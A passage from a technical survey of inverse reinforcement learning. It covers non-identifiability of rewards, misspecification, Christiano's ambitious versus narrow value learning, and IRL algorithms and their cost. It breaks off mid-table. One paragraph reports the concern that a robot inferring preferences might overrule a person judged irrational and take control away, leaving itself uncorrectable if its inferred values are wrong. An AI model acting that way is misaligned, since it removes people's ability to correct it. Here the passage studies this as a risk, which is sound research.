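They call the rule from reward to behaviour a *planner*, $p$, and describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$. A pair is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. They assume the observer knows the policy perfectly, and so can predict what the person would do in every situation. Any reward can be paired with a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward is. That pair is compatible, so the policy rules out no reward. Data from a second environment can help when the researcher knows how the expert plans, but may not help when the planner is unknown.

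This ignorance can be costly. The *regret* of a policy under a reward is the amount by which its value falls short of the best possible value. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017). If each reward can take any value between −1 and 1, then for every policy $\pi$ an assistant might follow,

$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

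The bound holds because $-R$ is a candidate whenever $R$ is. Suppose the greatest possible regret occurs under a reward for which the best policy scores 10 and the worst −10. A policy that scores 3 has a regret of 7. If the person's true reward is the negative of this one, the same policy scores −3 while the best scores 10, so its regret is 13. The two regrets add up to 20 for any policy, so one of them is always at least 10. An assistant given only the person's behaviour therefore can't guarantee a regret below 10.

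### Why simplicity does not single out the true reward

Results like this usually disappear once the learner prefers simple explanations, since a planner built to ignore its input looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help. They describe three degenerate pairs, all compatible with the observed policy:

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the person |
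|---|---|---|
| Returns the observed policy, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action, 0 for any other | Wants to do exactly what they do, and never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action, 0 for any other | Dislikes everything they do, and always chooses the worst action |

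The complexity of an object here is the length of the shortest program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Running the planner in a compatible pair on its reward produces the policy, so the policy can't be much more complex than any compatible pair. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code, such as a loop that finds the largest number in a list. Therefore, no compatible pair can be much simpler than the degenerate ones.

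Even when a planner and reward together match our ordinary judgements about the person, another pair produces the same behaviour. Its reward has the opposite sign, and its planner reverses that sign before planning. The program for this pair is only slightly longer, but under this pair the person wants the opposite of everything we thought.

The proof depends on the programming language, because somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest possible program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as changing a sign, have short programs. They also consider penalising slow programs. This penalty does not rule out the planner that ignores its reward, since that planner only has to run the policy. It does not rule out the other two either, if planners may read the reward's source code. Limiting the complexity of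 only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward.

The claim that the sensible pair is much *more* complex than the degenerate ones is a weaker step. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and argue for it qualitatively. A full account of a person has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and some people change theirs after hearing an argument.

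The conjecture matters because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit of program. If the degenerate pairs and the sign-reversed pair each needed 20 bits more than the sensible pair, the prior would make the sensible pair about a million times as probable as any one of them, even though they are nearly as simple. But if describing a person's biases takes thousands of bits beyond the policy itself, the same prior makes a degenerate pair overwhelmingly more probable. The second case seems more likely for humans, though nobody has proved it.

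Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as approximately rational. Observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about who is acting irrationally, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

An observer might be able to infer what the expert wants from the process behind the behaviour. In one example, Alice holds a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet, either to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win. The call is the same in both cases, but her decision procedure differs. She wants the money if she calculates the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, and she wants to flatter Bob if she judges his confidence and calls when she is likely to lose. Reading the procedure helps only if the observer knows what its internal variables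 stand for, which is much harder to work out for a brain than for a program with labelled variables.

### When the model is slightly wrong

Standard IRL avoids the impossibility result by fixing the planner in advance. Optimality and its noisy variants are strong normative assumptions, and people do not satisfy them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if the model of the agent is wrong, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be the agent's own. The algorithm may therefore give no sign of the error.

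In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate found which errors each model tolerates when the discount factor and dynamics are correct. The optimality model tolerates none. The Boltzmann model still gives a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the expert takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often, whatever the pattern of mistakes. If the reward also has to rank all the other policies correctly, the only permissible error is in $\beta$ for the Boltzmann model and in $\alpha$ for the maximum causal entropy model. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this holds for a maximum causal entropy expert because an incorrect noise level only rescales the inferred reward.

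Yet the rationality coefficient $\beta$ matters in practice. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods need the designer to set it, and that a wrong value can bias or eliminate the learning signal. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) found in simulations and a user study that overestimating people's rationality can severely damage the inferred reward.

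The disagreement probably arises because the theorems assume that the learner knows the expert's policy exactly, while a real learner has a limited number of recordings. Suppose one action is worth 1 more than another under the correct reward, and 1 less under a wrong reward. If the expert slips once and takes the worse action, the odds in favour of the wrong reward are multiplied by $e^\beta$, which is about 2.7 for $\beta = 1$ and 22,000 for $\beta = 10$. A learner that overestimates $\beta$ can become very confident in the wrong reward after one mistake.

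Estimating $\beta$ separately for each type of feedback improved the results in the 2022 study, even when people had systematic biases. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a separate coefficient for each feature of the task. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup may watch for spills and forget about the laptop underneath, and the learner shouldn't conclude that the person doesn't care about the laptop. The robot asks for new demonstrations in which the person attends to the neglected features, and then gives those features a high coefficient.

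### How large the errors can be

The 2023 results only distinguish rewards that are equivalent from rewards that are not. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the size of the error with a *STARC distance*:

$$d(R_1, R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert s(R_1) - s(R_2) \rVert_2.$$

Here $s(R)$ is the standardised reward, which is the smallest version of $R$ that shaping and redistribution can produce, divided by its length. At a distance of 0, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and at a distance of 1 they rank them in reverse. Most pairs of rewards are close to 0.5 apart, so an inferred reward at that distance from the true one is about as useful as a random guess. Ordinary distance between the reward tables would be misleading, because $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$ are almost the same table but rank policies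 in opposite orders.

Let $f$ be the assumed model and $g$ the rule the expert really follows. Then $f$ is *$\varepsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$* if four conditions hold:

1. If $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, then $d(R_1, R_2) \le \varepsilon$.
2. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, then $d(R_1, R_2) \le \varepsilon$.
3. Every policy that $g$ can produce, $f$ can produce too.
4. $f$ and $g$ are not the same rule.

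Condition 1 is the main requirement. It ensures that the error is at most $\varepsilon$ when $R_2$ is the expert's true reward and $R_1$ is the reward the algorithm infers. Condition 2 excludes models that would fail even if they were correct, and condition 3 ensures that some reward fits the data.

For both noisy models, Skalse and Abate prove that robustness holds exactly when the expert behaves as the model predicts for some reward within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar assumption and shows that if a nearby reward explains the expert's behaviour in every environment under consideration, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert does, apart from error due to limited data. This assumption could describe a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the goal. But many small errors in the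 model are not equivalent to small errors in the reward.

One such error is a slight change in the observed policy. In the A–B–G example with $\beta = 10$, if the reward for going right at B is reduced to 0.001, a Boltzmann expert goes right 50.0 percent of the time. If the reward is −0.001, the expert goes right 49.8 percent of the time. The two experts want opposite things, but it would take over 100,000 recorded choices to tell them apart reliably. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee an error below 1 if the observed policy is even slightly wrong. This result covers both noisy models.

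Excluding very small rewards doesn't restore the guarantee. A reward can be large overall but contain only a tiny real preference, if the rest is a shaping term, which has no effect on behaviour.

A wrong discount factor causes trouble because shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged only at the discount factor it was designed for. Skalse and Abate use an environment in which the agent can go straight from the start to the finish or visit a midpoint first. Suppose one person receives 90 for going to the midpoint and loses 100 on leaving it. If the person's discount factor is 0.9, the later loss is worth 90 at the start, so the two routes are equally good. A second person with the same discount factor loses 90 first and gains 100 afterwards, and is also indifferent. A researcher who believes that both use a factor of 0.95 will infer the same reward for both, because they behave identically.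 At 0.95, however, the first person's reward makes the detour worse than the direct route by 5, and the second person's makes it better by 5, so the inferred reward cannot be right for both.

The learned reward can still rank policies wrongly when judged at the true discount factor of 0.9. A reward of 95 followed by a loss of 100 also fits the indifferent behaviour if one assumes 0.95, but at 0.9 it makes the detour look better by 5. The reward and loss can be scaled up without limit, so even a tiny error in the discount factor can change the ranking. According to the theorem, if the discount factor is wrong at all, no model unaffected by shaping can guarantee an error below 0.5 unless actions have no influence on what happens next.

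The same limit applies if the assumed dynamics are wrong. On a slippery grid, for example, an expert's attempt to move right might lead right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each outcome. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal. An attempt to move right earns an average of 1 under both, so the expert's attempts fit both. On a grid that isn't slippery, moving right earns 1 under the first reward but −1 under the second.

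These results are worst cases over all possible rewards, so they are less damaging than they sound. In the detour example, an error of 0.0001 in the discount factor shifts the comparison by 1 only if the loan is 10,000. A designer who knows that the real rewards are much smaller can rule out such loans. The 2023 paper gives an extreme case in which only one transition carries any reward, so the discount factor has no effect on which policies are optimal. Such restrictions help only if the true reward satisfies them. The error in the discount factor may also be larger than 0.0001, since published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

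### Learning the expert's mistakes

If no fixed model is accurate, a system could learn one from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They modelled the demonstrator's planning with a *differentiable planner*, which gradient descent can adjust, and fitted it to behaviour. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the approach relied either on supervised learning of the planner or on starting it close to noisy rationality. Both are normative assumptions, so the work doesn't contradict the impossibility result.

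Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could give a better reward than assuming the wrong bias, but that replacing an exact planner with a differentiable one lost far more than this gained. They recommended combining flexible learning with known human biases. The loss came from the planning technology of 2019, and better differentiable planners could reduce it, but they would not remove the need to assume something about the expert's rationality.

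Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) instead assume only how bad each demonstrator can be. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, they take several imperfect demonstrators and declare for each a number $\varepsilon_k$, the furthest that demonstrator $k$ may fall short of the best policy under the true reward. A reward stays in the feasible set only if it satisfies all these limits:

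$$\max_{\pi} V_R^{\pi} - V_R^{\pi_k} \le \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k.$$

Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of candidate rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can shrink toward the rewards under which the ideal policy is optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to ideal. The demonstrators must together cover the task, meaning that every badly wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's limit.

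Kim and colleagues' first experiment used a grid of 20 by 20 cells with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. In the harder version, each demonstrator knew about only one portal. The researchers inferred a reward from 100 recordings per demonstrator, then measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy when both were scored by that reward, where 0 is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the feasible-set method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with a maximum-entropy method. In the easier version, where each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, the feasible-set method reached 0.002 and the maximum-entropy method 0.330.

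They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge answers to arithmetic problems that required calls to five tools. There were up to five demonstrators, each of whom used one tool correctly and the others incorrectly. They measured how often the model rated a correct answer above one with at most one error. The feasible-set method averaged 70 percent and the maximum-entropy method 32 percent, below the 50 percent a constant reward would get. Maximum entropy tends to assign high reward to whatever is common in the data, and with five demonstrators, four get any given tool wrong.

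Despite this comparison, the method still relies on assumptions about rationality. It fails if a declared limit is too strict, because the set may then exclude the true reward. In practice the limits are often unknown, and Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them. A constant reward also satisfies every limit. To exclude it, they choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy believed to be much worse, such as the pretrained language model before fine-tuning. This belief is also a normative assumption, though much weaker than Boltzmann rationality.

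### How much to infer about what people want

The effect of a wrong model $f$ of the expert depends on what the reward is for. The algorithm chose $\hat R$ so that $f(\hat R) = \pi$, so applying $f$ to $\hat R$ reproduces the expert's behaviour, including mistakes, even if $f$ is wrong. A system meant to outperform the expert has to optimise $\hat R$ properly, so it relies on $f$ correctly separating the expert's mistakes from the expert's aims.

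Russell's programme, which includes *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, needs that separation because the robot must serve the person's actual reward. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called inferring preferences from behaviour a particularly promising approach to AI safety, but argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that its central difficulty was unsolved. He posed the problem of finding any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He thought researchers had made very little progress on it in general.

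Christiano's reason anticipates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. In most of machine learning a more accurate model is better, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets us imitate them. Any improvement on the person comes from the model of their errors, which Christiano called "the main affair". We can't tell which parts of the person's behaviour are errors from how accurately a model predicts it. Christiano accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

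The ambitious programme may also give a machine reasons to overrule people. Milli and colleagues, including Russell, argued in 2017 that a robot serving human preferences should not blindly obey an irrational person. Armstrong and Mindermann respond that by the same logic such a robot would take control away from that person. If it has also inferred the wrong preferences, nobody can then correct it.

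Christiano distinguished two aims in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (Arbital, 2015). An ambitious system learns what a person wants in the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing it after the person dies. A narrow system learns, for example, that the person wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or wants to fix a bug without creating new ones. Ambitious learning has to cover situations that nobody has encountered, and *What is narrow value learning?* observes that people haven't yet developed criteria for judging them. Narrow learning avoids this problem because it isn't expected to generalise as far. Its simplest form is imitation.

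Christiano conceded that narrow learning might not be enough, because a capable machine could make far better plans than humans would think of, and people will want to use them. But he thought researchers had dismissed it too quickly. A system can narrowly learn goals such as keeping people in control of their AI systems and helping them understand their own wishes better. A capable system could use its full abilities to pursue these goals, leave the harder questions to people, and help them make fewer mistakes as they deliberate. This defence requires the system to learn a reliable concept of "meaningful control", which is far less than everything a person values, but the evidence for it still comes from people who make mistakes.

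## How a reward is inferred and what the computation costs

Once a researcher has chosen a behavioural model, finding a reward that fits the demonstrations is a computational problem. Most algorithms guess a reward, work out how an agent with that reward would behave, compare this behaviour with the expert's and adjust the guess. Working out the behaviour requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem for each new guess. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) call this counter-intuitive in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, because it turns the fairly easy problem of imitating somebody into a long series of harder ones.

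### A linear programme for a known policy

The first method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* avoids the repetition by assuming that the researcher knows what the expert does in every state. Let $P_E$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the expert acts, and let $P_a$ be the same table for some other action $a$. If $R$ lists the reward of every state, the expert's values satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_E V$, which rearranges to $V = (I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Substituting this into the condition for a feasible reward gives

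$$(P_E - P_a)(I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The reward is the only unknown, and it enters linearly. Choosing the reward with the largest margin, under a cap on its size, is therefore a linear programme, which standard software solves reliably.

Inverting the matrix takes the most computation. According to Rawat and Rust, the number of operations needed to solve a linear system of this kind is roughly the cube of the number of states. Abbeel and Ng's grid world has 16,384 cells, so it would need about 4.4 trillion operations, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. A problem with 200 million states would need about $8 \times 10^{24}$, which would take 250 years at a quadrillion operations per second, unless most entries in the table are zero and the software can skip them.

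Researchers rarely know an expert's whole policy, and applied work with human experts usually has only sampled recordings, according to *Learning from humans*, an explainer in the magazine The Gradient. For that case, Ng and Russell replaced the list of rewards with a weighted sum of features and compared the expert with a growing collection of other policies. Each new policy is the best one for the latest guess at the reward, so the method again has to solve a reinforcement learning problem for each guess. Lecture slides from Brown University describe the original proposal as not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

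### Matching the expert's feature totals

Abbeel and Ng turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. It looks for a policy whose feature totals $\mu(\pi)$ come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's totals $\mu_E$:

1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights $w$, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
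3. Stop if that margin is $\varepsilon$ or less.
4. Solve the reinforcement learning problem for the reward $w \cdot \phi(s)$ and add the resulting policy to the collection.
5. Estimate the new policy's feature totals and go back to step 2.

A simpler version replaces the optimisation in step 2 with a projection. Suppose there are two features, time in the right-hand lane and time spent close behind another car. The expert's totals are 6 and 3, and the starting policy's are 2 and 5. The first reward's weights are the expert's totals minus the starting policy's, which gives 4 for the right-hand lane and −2 for tailgating. Suppose the best policy for this reward has totals of 8 and 1, which overshoots the expert on both features. The algorithm then finds the mixture of the two policies that comes closest to the expert. Using the new policy on 62 percent of drives and the old one on the rest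 gives totals of about 5.7 and 2.5, which reduces the distance to the expert from 4.5 to 0.6.

The next reward is again the remaining difference, about 0.3 for the right-hand lane and 0.5 for tailgating. It now rewards tailgating because the mixture tailgates less than the expert. The weights in any one round correct the learner's behaviour, so they don't describe the expert.

When the algorithm stops, at least one policy in the collection performs within $\varepsilon$ of the expert under the expert's true reward, but the algorithm doesn't identify which one. A designer can test the candidates by hand, and with $k$ features never needs to examine more than $k+1$ of them. Alternatively, the learner can use the closest mixture of these policies, choosing one at random at the start of each run. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the loss grows in proportion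 to the largest approximation error.

The number of rounds, and therefore of reinforcement learning problems, is at most of the order of

$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}.$$

For 64 features and a tolerance of 1 percent of the largest possible total, the formula gives about 5.6 million rounds before any constant factor. Abbeel and Ng's plots of convergence on the grid world cover only 30 rounds. The formula is useful because it shows that the number of rounds, like the number of demonstrations, does not depend on the number of states.

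### A probability for every reward

Feature matching doesn't say how confident anyone should be in a reward. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), instead assign a probability to every candidate. They multiply each reward's prior probability by the probability that an expert with that reward would have taken the recorded actions:

$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_{(s,a)} \pi_R(a \mid s).$$

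The product runs over the recorded states and actions, and $\pi_R$ is the Boltzmann model's policy for an expert with reward $R$.

Suppose the A–B–G example has only two candidate rewards, the original reward of 1 for going right at B and a reward of zero everywhere. They are equally plausible beforehand, and $\beta$ is 10. The expert goes right on 8 of 10 recorded visits to B. The probability of going right at B is 73 percent under the original reward and 50 percent under the zero reward. The record is therefore about six times as probable under the original reward, and the probability of that reward rises from 50 to 86 percent. No amount of data would change the odds between the original reward and a shaped version of it. The Bayesian method shows this ambiguity because it gives a probability for each candidate rather than a single answer.

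The price is that the Boltzmann model uses the optimal action values, and computing them means solving a separate planning problem for each candidate. In practice there are infinitely many candidates, so the algorithm takes a random walk through the space of rewards and spends more time where the probability is high. Ten thousand steps mean planning ten thousand times. Bajgar, Abate and Gatsis (2024) found a cheaper route in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which is to walk through the action values instead. Going from rewards to values requires planning, but going back requires only

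$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_b Q(s',b)\big],$$

which is one average for each state and action. Their method scales better than Ramachandran and Amir's on problems with finitely many states, and it also works on continuous ones.

### Maximum entropy and its gradient

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers. Many different probability distributions over routes have the same average features as the drivers' own routes. The researchers chose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would express a preference that the feature averages don't support. When each action has a certain outcome, as a turn at a junction does, this distribution is

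$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta} e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is a complete route, $f_\zeta$ lists its feature totals, $\theta$ holds the reward weights and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two routes with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely.

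The maximum entropy model and the Boltzmann model in Bayesian IRL can make different predictions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from home to work. One starts to the left, and the other two start to the right and split later. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann model divides the probability equally at each junction, so the left-hand route gets one half and the others get one quarter each. Its prediction for the drive home may be different, because the routes branch at different places in that direction.

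Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make the recorded routes most probable. If $\tilde f$ is the average of the recorded routes' features, the average log-probability is

$$L(\theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(\theta).$$

The derivative of the first term is $\tilde f$. For the second term, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla \log Z(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\sum_\zeta f_\zeta\, e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta} = \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta,$$

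which is the average feature total of the routes the model predicts. The gradient is therefore the expert's feature totals minus the learner's expected totals:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta.$$

At the best weights the gradient is zero, so the totals match and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. When the dynamics are deterministic, every local maximum of $L$ is a global maximum, so following the gradient uphill leads to the best weights.

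Suppose the only feature is the number of left turns, and the three routes have 0, 1 and 5 of them. With a weight of zero, the model's expected number of left turns is 2, while the recorded drivers average 0.5. The gradient is −1.5, so the weight falls. At a weight of −0.15, the expected number is 1.4, which is still too high. The weight settles at about −0.6, where the expected number is 0.5.

One cannot list the routes like this on a real map. On a street grid of 20 by 20 blocks, there are about 138 billion shortest routes between opposite corners. But there are only 441 junctions, and every route through a junction has the same options from there on. Ziebart and colleagues use this to compute the expected totals without listing any routes. One iteration goes as follows:

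1. Compute the reward of every state from the current weights.
2. Work backwards from the destination. For each state $s$, add up $e^{\text{reward}}$ over all the ways of continuing, using the sums already computed for the next states. Call the result $Z_s$.
3. Divide each action's share of $Z_s$ by $Z_s$, which gives the probability of that action.
4. Work forwards from the starting point with these probabilities, and record how often the learner expects to visit each state.
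5. Multiply the visits by the features, subtract the result from the expert's totals and adjust the weights in that direction.

Steps 2 and 3 solve the full reinforcement learning problem. The logarithm of $Z_s$ is the noisy expert's value function $V(s)$ with a noise level of 1 and no discounting, and the probabilities in step 3 are that expert's policy. Changing the weights changes every value, so each iteration must solve the problem again. When the outcomes of actions are uncertain, the exact calculation is generally infeasible, so Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on the driver's choices.

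"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on a map of Pittsburgh with more than 300,000 road segments, using data from 25 taxi drivers who covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. After discarding short, circular and noisy trips, the researchers trained on about 1,850 trips and tested on 7,403, considering only reasonably good routes to save computing time. The learned reward had 22 features, including road types, speeds and turns. The best route under this reward matched at least 90 percent of the driver's actual route by distance on 53.0 percent of test trips, compared with 50.8 percent for the best version of the Boltzmann model, 46.6 percent for a maximum-margin method and 43.1 percent for a fixed reward that favoured the fastest route.

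### What "intractable" would mean here

Computer scientists usually call a problem intractable if the computation needed to solve it grows exponentially with its size. The sum over routes is tractable by this definition when the researcher has a map and the number of states is manageable. Although the number of routes grows exponentially with their length, the calculation processes each state and action only once per step.

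The inner loop finds a new solution after each adjustment to the reward, so the total computation is that of one solution multiplied by the number of adjustments. This repetition doesn't by itself make the computation exponential either. With 500 adjustments, inferring the reward takes roughly 500 times as much computation as training once on a hand-written reward. That can be prohibitive if a single training run takes a week, but it can be trivial with a fast planner.

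The computation needed for one solution can grow exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. According to Rawat and Rust, one sweep of the standard planning method takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. A robot arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds, so dividing each into just ten levels gives $10^{12}$ states. Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 proof by Chow and Tsitsiklis that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the number of continuous variables in the worst case. On some problems, neural networks can avoid this growth by approximating the values with far fewer numbers. Planning with a fixed reward is just as hard, but the designer only has to do it once.

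### A tree with a million paths

A learner without a map has to explore, and exploration also has an exponential worst case. Swamy and colleagues prove this with a tree, which is like a building where every room has a left door and a right door, and no two sequences of doors lead to the same room. After 20 doors there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible final rooms. The expert always goes left. Each candidate reward gives 1 for one final room and 0 for everything else.

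An IRL algorithm picks a candidate reward and runs reinforcement learning to find the best policy for it. The learner can locate the reward only by reaching it, and entering a wrong room doesn't indicate where to look next, so in the worst case it has to try every room. At 20 seconds per attempt, this would take about eight months for one candidate reward, and each additional door would double the time. Swamy and colleagues show that with $|A|$ actions and $T$ steps, standard IRL can need on the order of $|A|^T$ interactions to reach even half of the best possible value.

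The search is unnecessary because the demonstrations already show the expert's route. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a similar tree. The current guess at the reward may mistakenly reward another room as well as the expert's final room. Standard IRL searches all policies for the best one, although the learner only needs to do as well as the expert.

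The proof adapts Sham Kakade's earlier proof about ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent with a correct fixed reward for reaching one particular room, but no demonstrations, also needs about a million attempts. In this example, only the IRL learner has the information needed to avoid them.

### Starting from the expert's states

Swamy and colleagues use that information by restarting the learner in states from the demonstrations. In the building, the learner starts in the expert's last room before the end, tries both doors and keeps the better one. It then starts one room earlier, tries both doors there and uses the door it already chose for the last step. Working back to the entrance takes 20 rounds of two attempts each, or 40 attempts instead of a million.

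The general method, called MMDP (moment matching by dynamic programming), learns a separate policy for each step. A second method, NRMM (no-regret moment matching), learns a single policy by restarting at a randomly chosen point of a demonstration, taking a random action and then following the current policy to the end. For both, the number of interactions per iteration is at most of the order of

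$$\frac{T^3|A|^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal F|}{\delta},$$

where $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal F|$ are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. Going from 20 doors to 40 multiplies this by about 16, counting the growth in the logarithm. It would multiply an exhaustive search by a million.

Errors can compound when the learner restarts at random points of the demonstration. If its average training error is $\bar\varepsilon$ over $T$ steps, its shortfall from the expert can be as large as $\bar\varepsilon T^2$, and Swamy and colleagues give an example that reaches this limit. Suppose a policy has a 20 percent chance of falling off a cliff on the first of 20 steps and makes no other mistakes. With random restarts, the learner practises the first step only one time in 20, so its average error is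 measured as 0.01. In actual use every run begins with that step, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4. Standard IRL starts every practice run at the beginning, so the measured error would be 0.2. The learner would have to fix the mistake to reduce that to 0.01, and its loss would then be at most 0.01 × 20 = 0.2.

Behavioural cloning, which needs no interaction, also has quadratic growth in the classical worst case. Restarts still have an advantage, because the learner sees what its own later choices lead to. Swamy and colleagues describe a track with three rows, where the aim is to stay in the top two and the expert always drives along the middle. Suppose the learner sometimes drifts down one row on the second step. A cloned policy copies the expert's first move and stays in the middle, so the drift takes it into the bottom row. MMDP has already tried out its second step, so it moves to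 the top row first, and the drift does no harm. Restarts compare less favourably with cloning in the cases where Foster and colleagues later proved that the clone's shortfall grows only linearly.

Swamy and colleagues' practical algorithm, FILTER, mixes the two ways of practising. With probability $\alpha$ the learner restarts from an expert state, and otherwise it starts from the beginning. The formal guarantee is the better of the two separate bounds,

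$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le \min(\bar\varepsilon T^2,\ \bar\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}\,T),$$

where $J$ now stands for total reward and $\bar\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the error measured from the normal start. This says less than it seems to, since training on a mixture does not ensure that either error is small. Swamy and colleagues concede that they could not prove more.

Experiments compared FILTER with a strong standard method on simulated walking robots and on mazes, with 25 demonstrations for each learner. In the walking tasks, a random action sometimes replaced the learner's own, to make the tasks too hard for plain copying. FILTER found good policies with fewer interactions in four of the five environments, over 10 runs each. Restarting from expert states half the time worked best for walking, where the robot has to learn to get up to speed before it can match the expert's gait. Restarting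 from expert states every time worked best in the mazes, where exploration is the main difficulty.

Restarts usually need a simulator because, as Wu and colleagues point out, nobody can place a real robot in the middle of a backflip. They instead use *pessimism*, assuming that actions absent from the data have low value. In the tree, the data contain no right turns, so the learner gives right turns a low value and goes left without searching. The learner still practises in the environment, and adding its own runs to the data helps it learn to recover from small mistakes.

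Even the simpler trick of adding the expert's recordings to the learner's stored experience saved time. On four simulated robots, the learner reached 90 percent of the expert's performance in 140 to 299 rounds of 5,000 steps each. One robot took 207 rounds with the recordings, but without them it had not reached that level after 438. Wu and colleagues note that this trick does not remove the exponential worst case, because the learner may still try every path to learn that it is worthless.

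### How many demonstrations are enough

Computation and practice are easy to get with a good simulator, but an expert's time is usually scarce. The number of demonstrations an algorithm needs depends on what it is meant to find. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) proved in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that estimating the whole feasible reward set, the most complete answer, requires a number of expert samples that grows at least in proportion to the number of states.

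The result holds even under conditions that favor the learner. The expert is deterministic, and the learner may ask what the expert would do in any state. The environment is a *linear Markov decision process*, in which a short list of $d$ known features determines both the rewards and the dynamics. This structure normally lets an algorithm handle very many states, because what it learns in one state carries over to others. It doesn't help here because it places no restriction on the expert's policy, so the expert's choice in one state need not reveal the choice in another. Lazzati and colleagues confirm that this is the obstacle by giving an efficient algorithm for the case where the expert's policy is known.

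The number of questions grows linearly with the number of states, which alone does not make the problem intractable. With a million states, asking a million questions might be feasible if the expert is a computer program. But no finite number of questions is enough when the states are continuous.

Lazzati and colleagues get round the limit by asking for less. They measure how badly a given reward fits the expert by its *non-compatibility*,

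$$\overline{\mathcal C}(r) = J^*(r) - J^{\pi_E}(r),$$

where $J^*(r)$ is the best possible total under $r$. This is the expert's regret, which Kim and colleagues capped for each of their imperfect demonstrators. Rewards in the feasible set score exactly zero, and a small positive score means that the expert would be nearly optimal.

Their example is an expert who can eat a muffin, a cake or a bad vegetable soup, and always picks the muffin:

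| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Non-compatibility |
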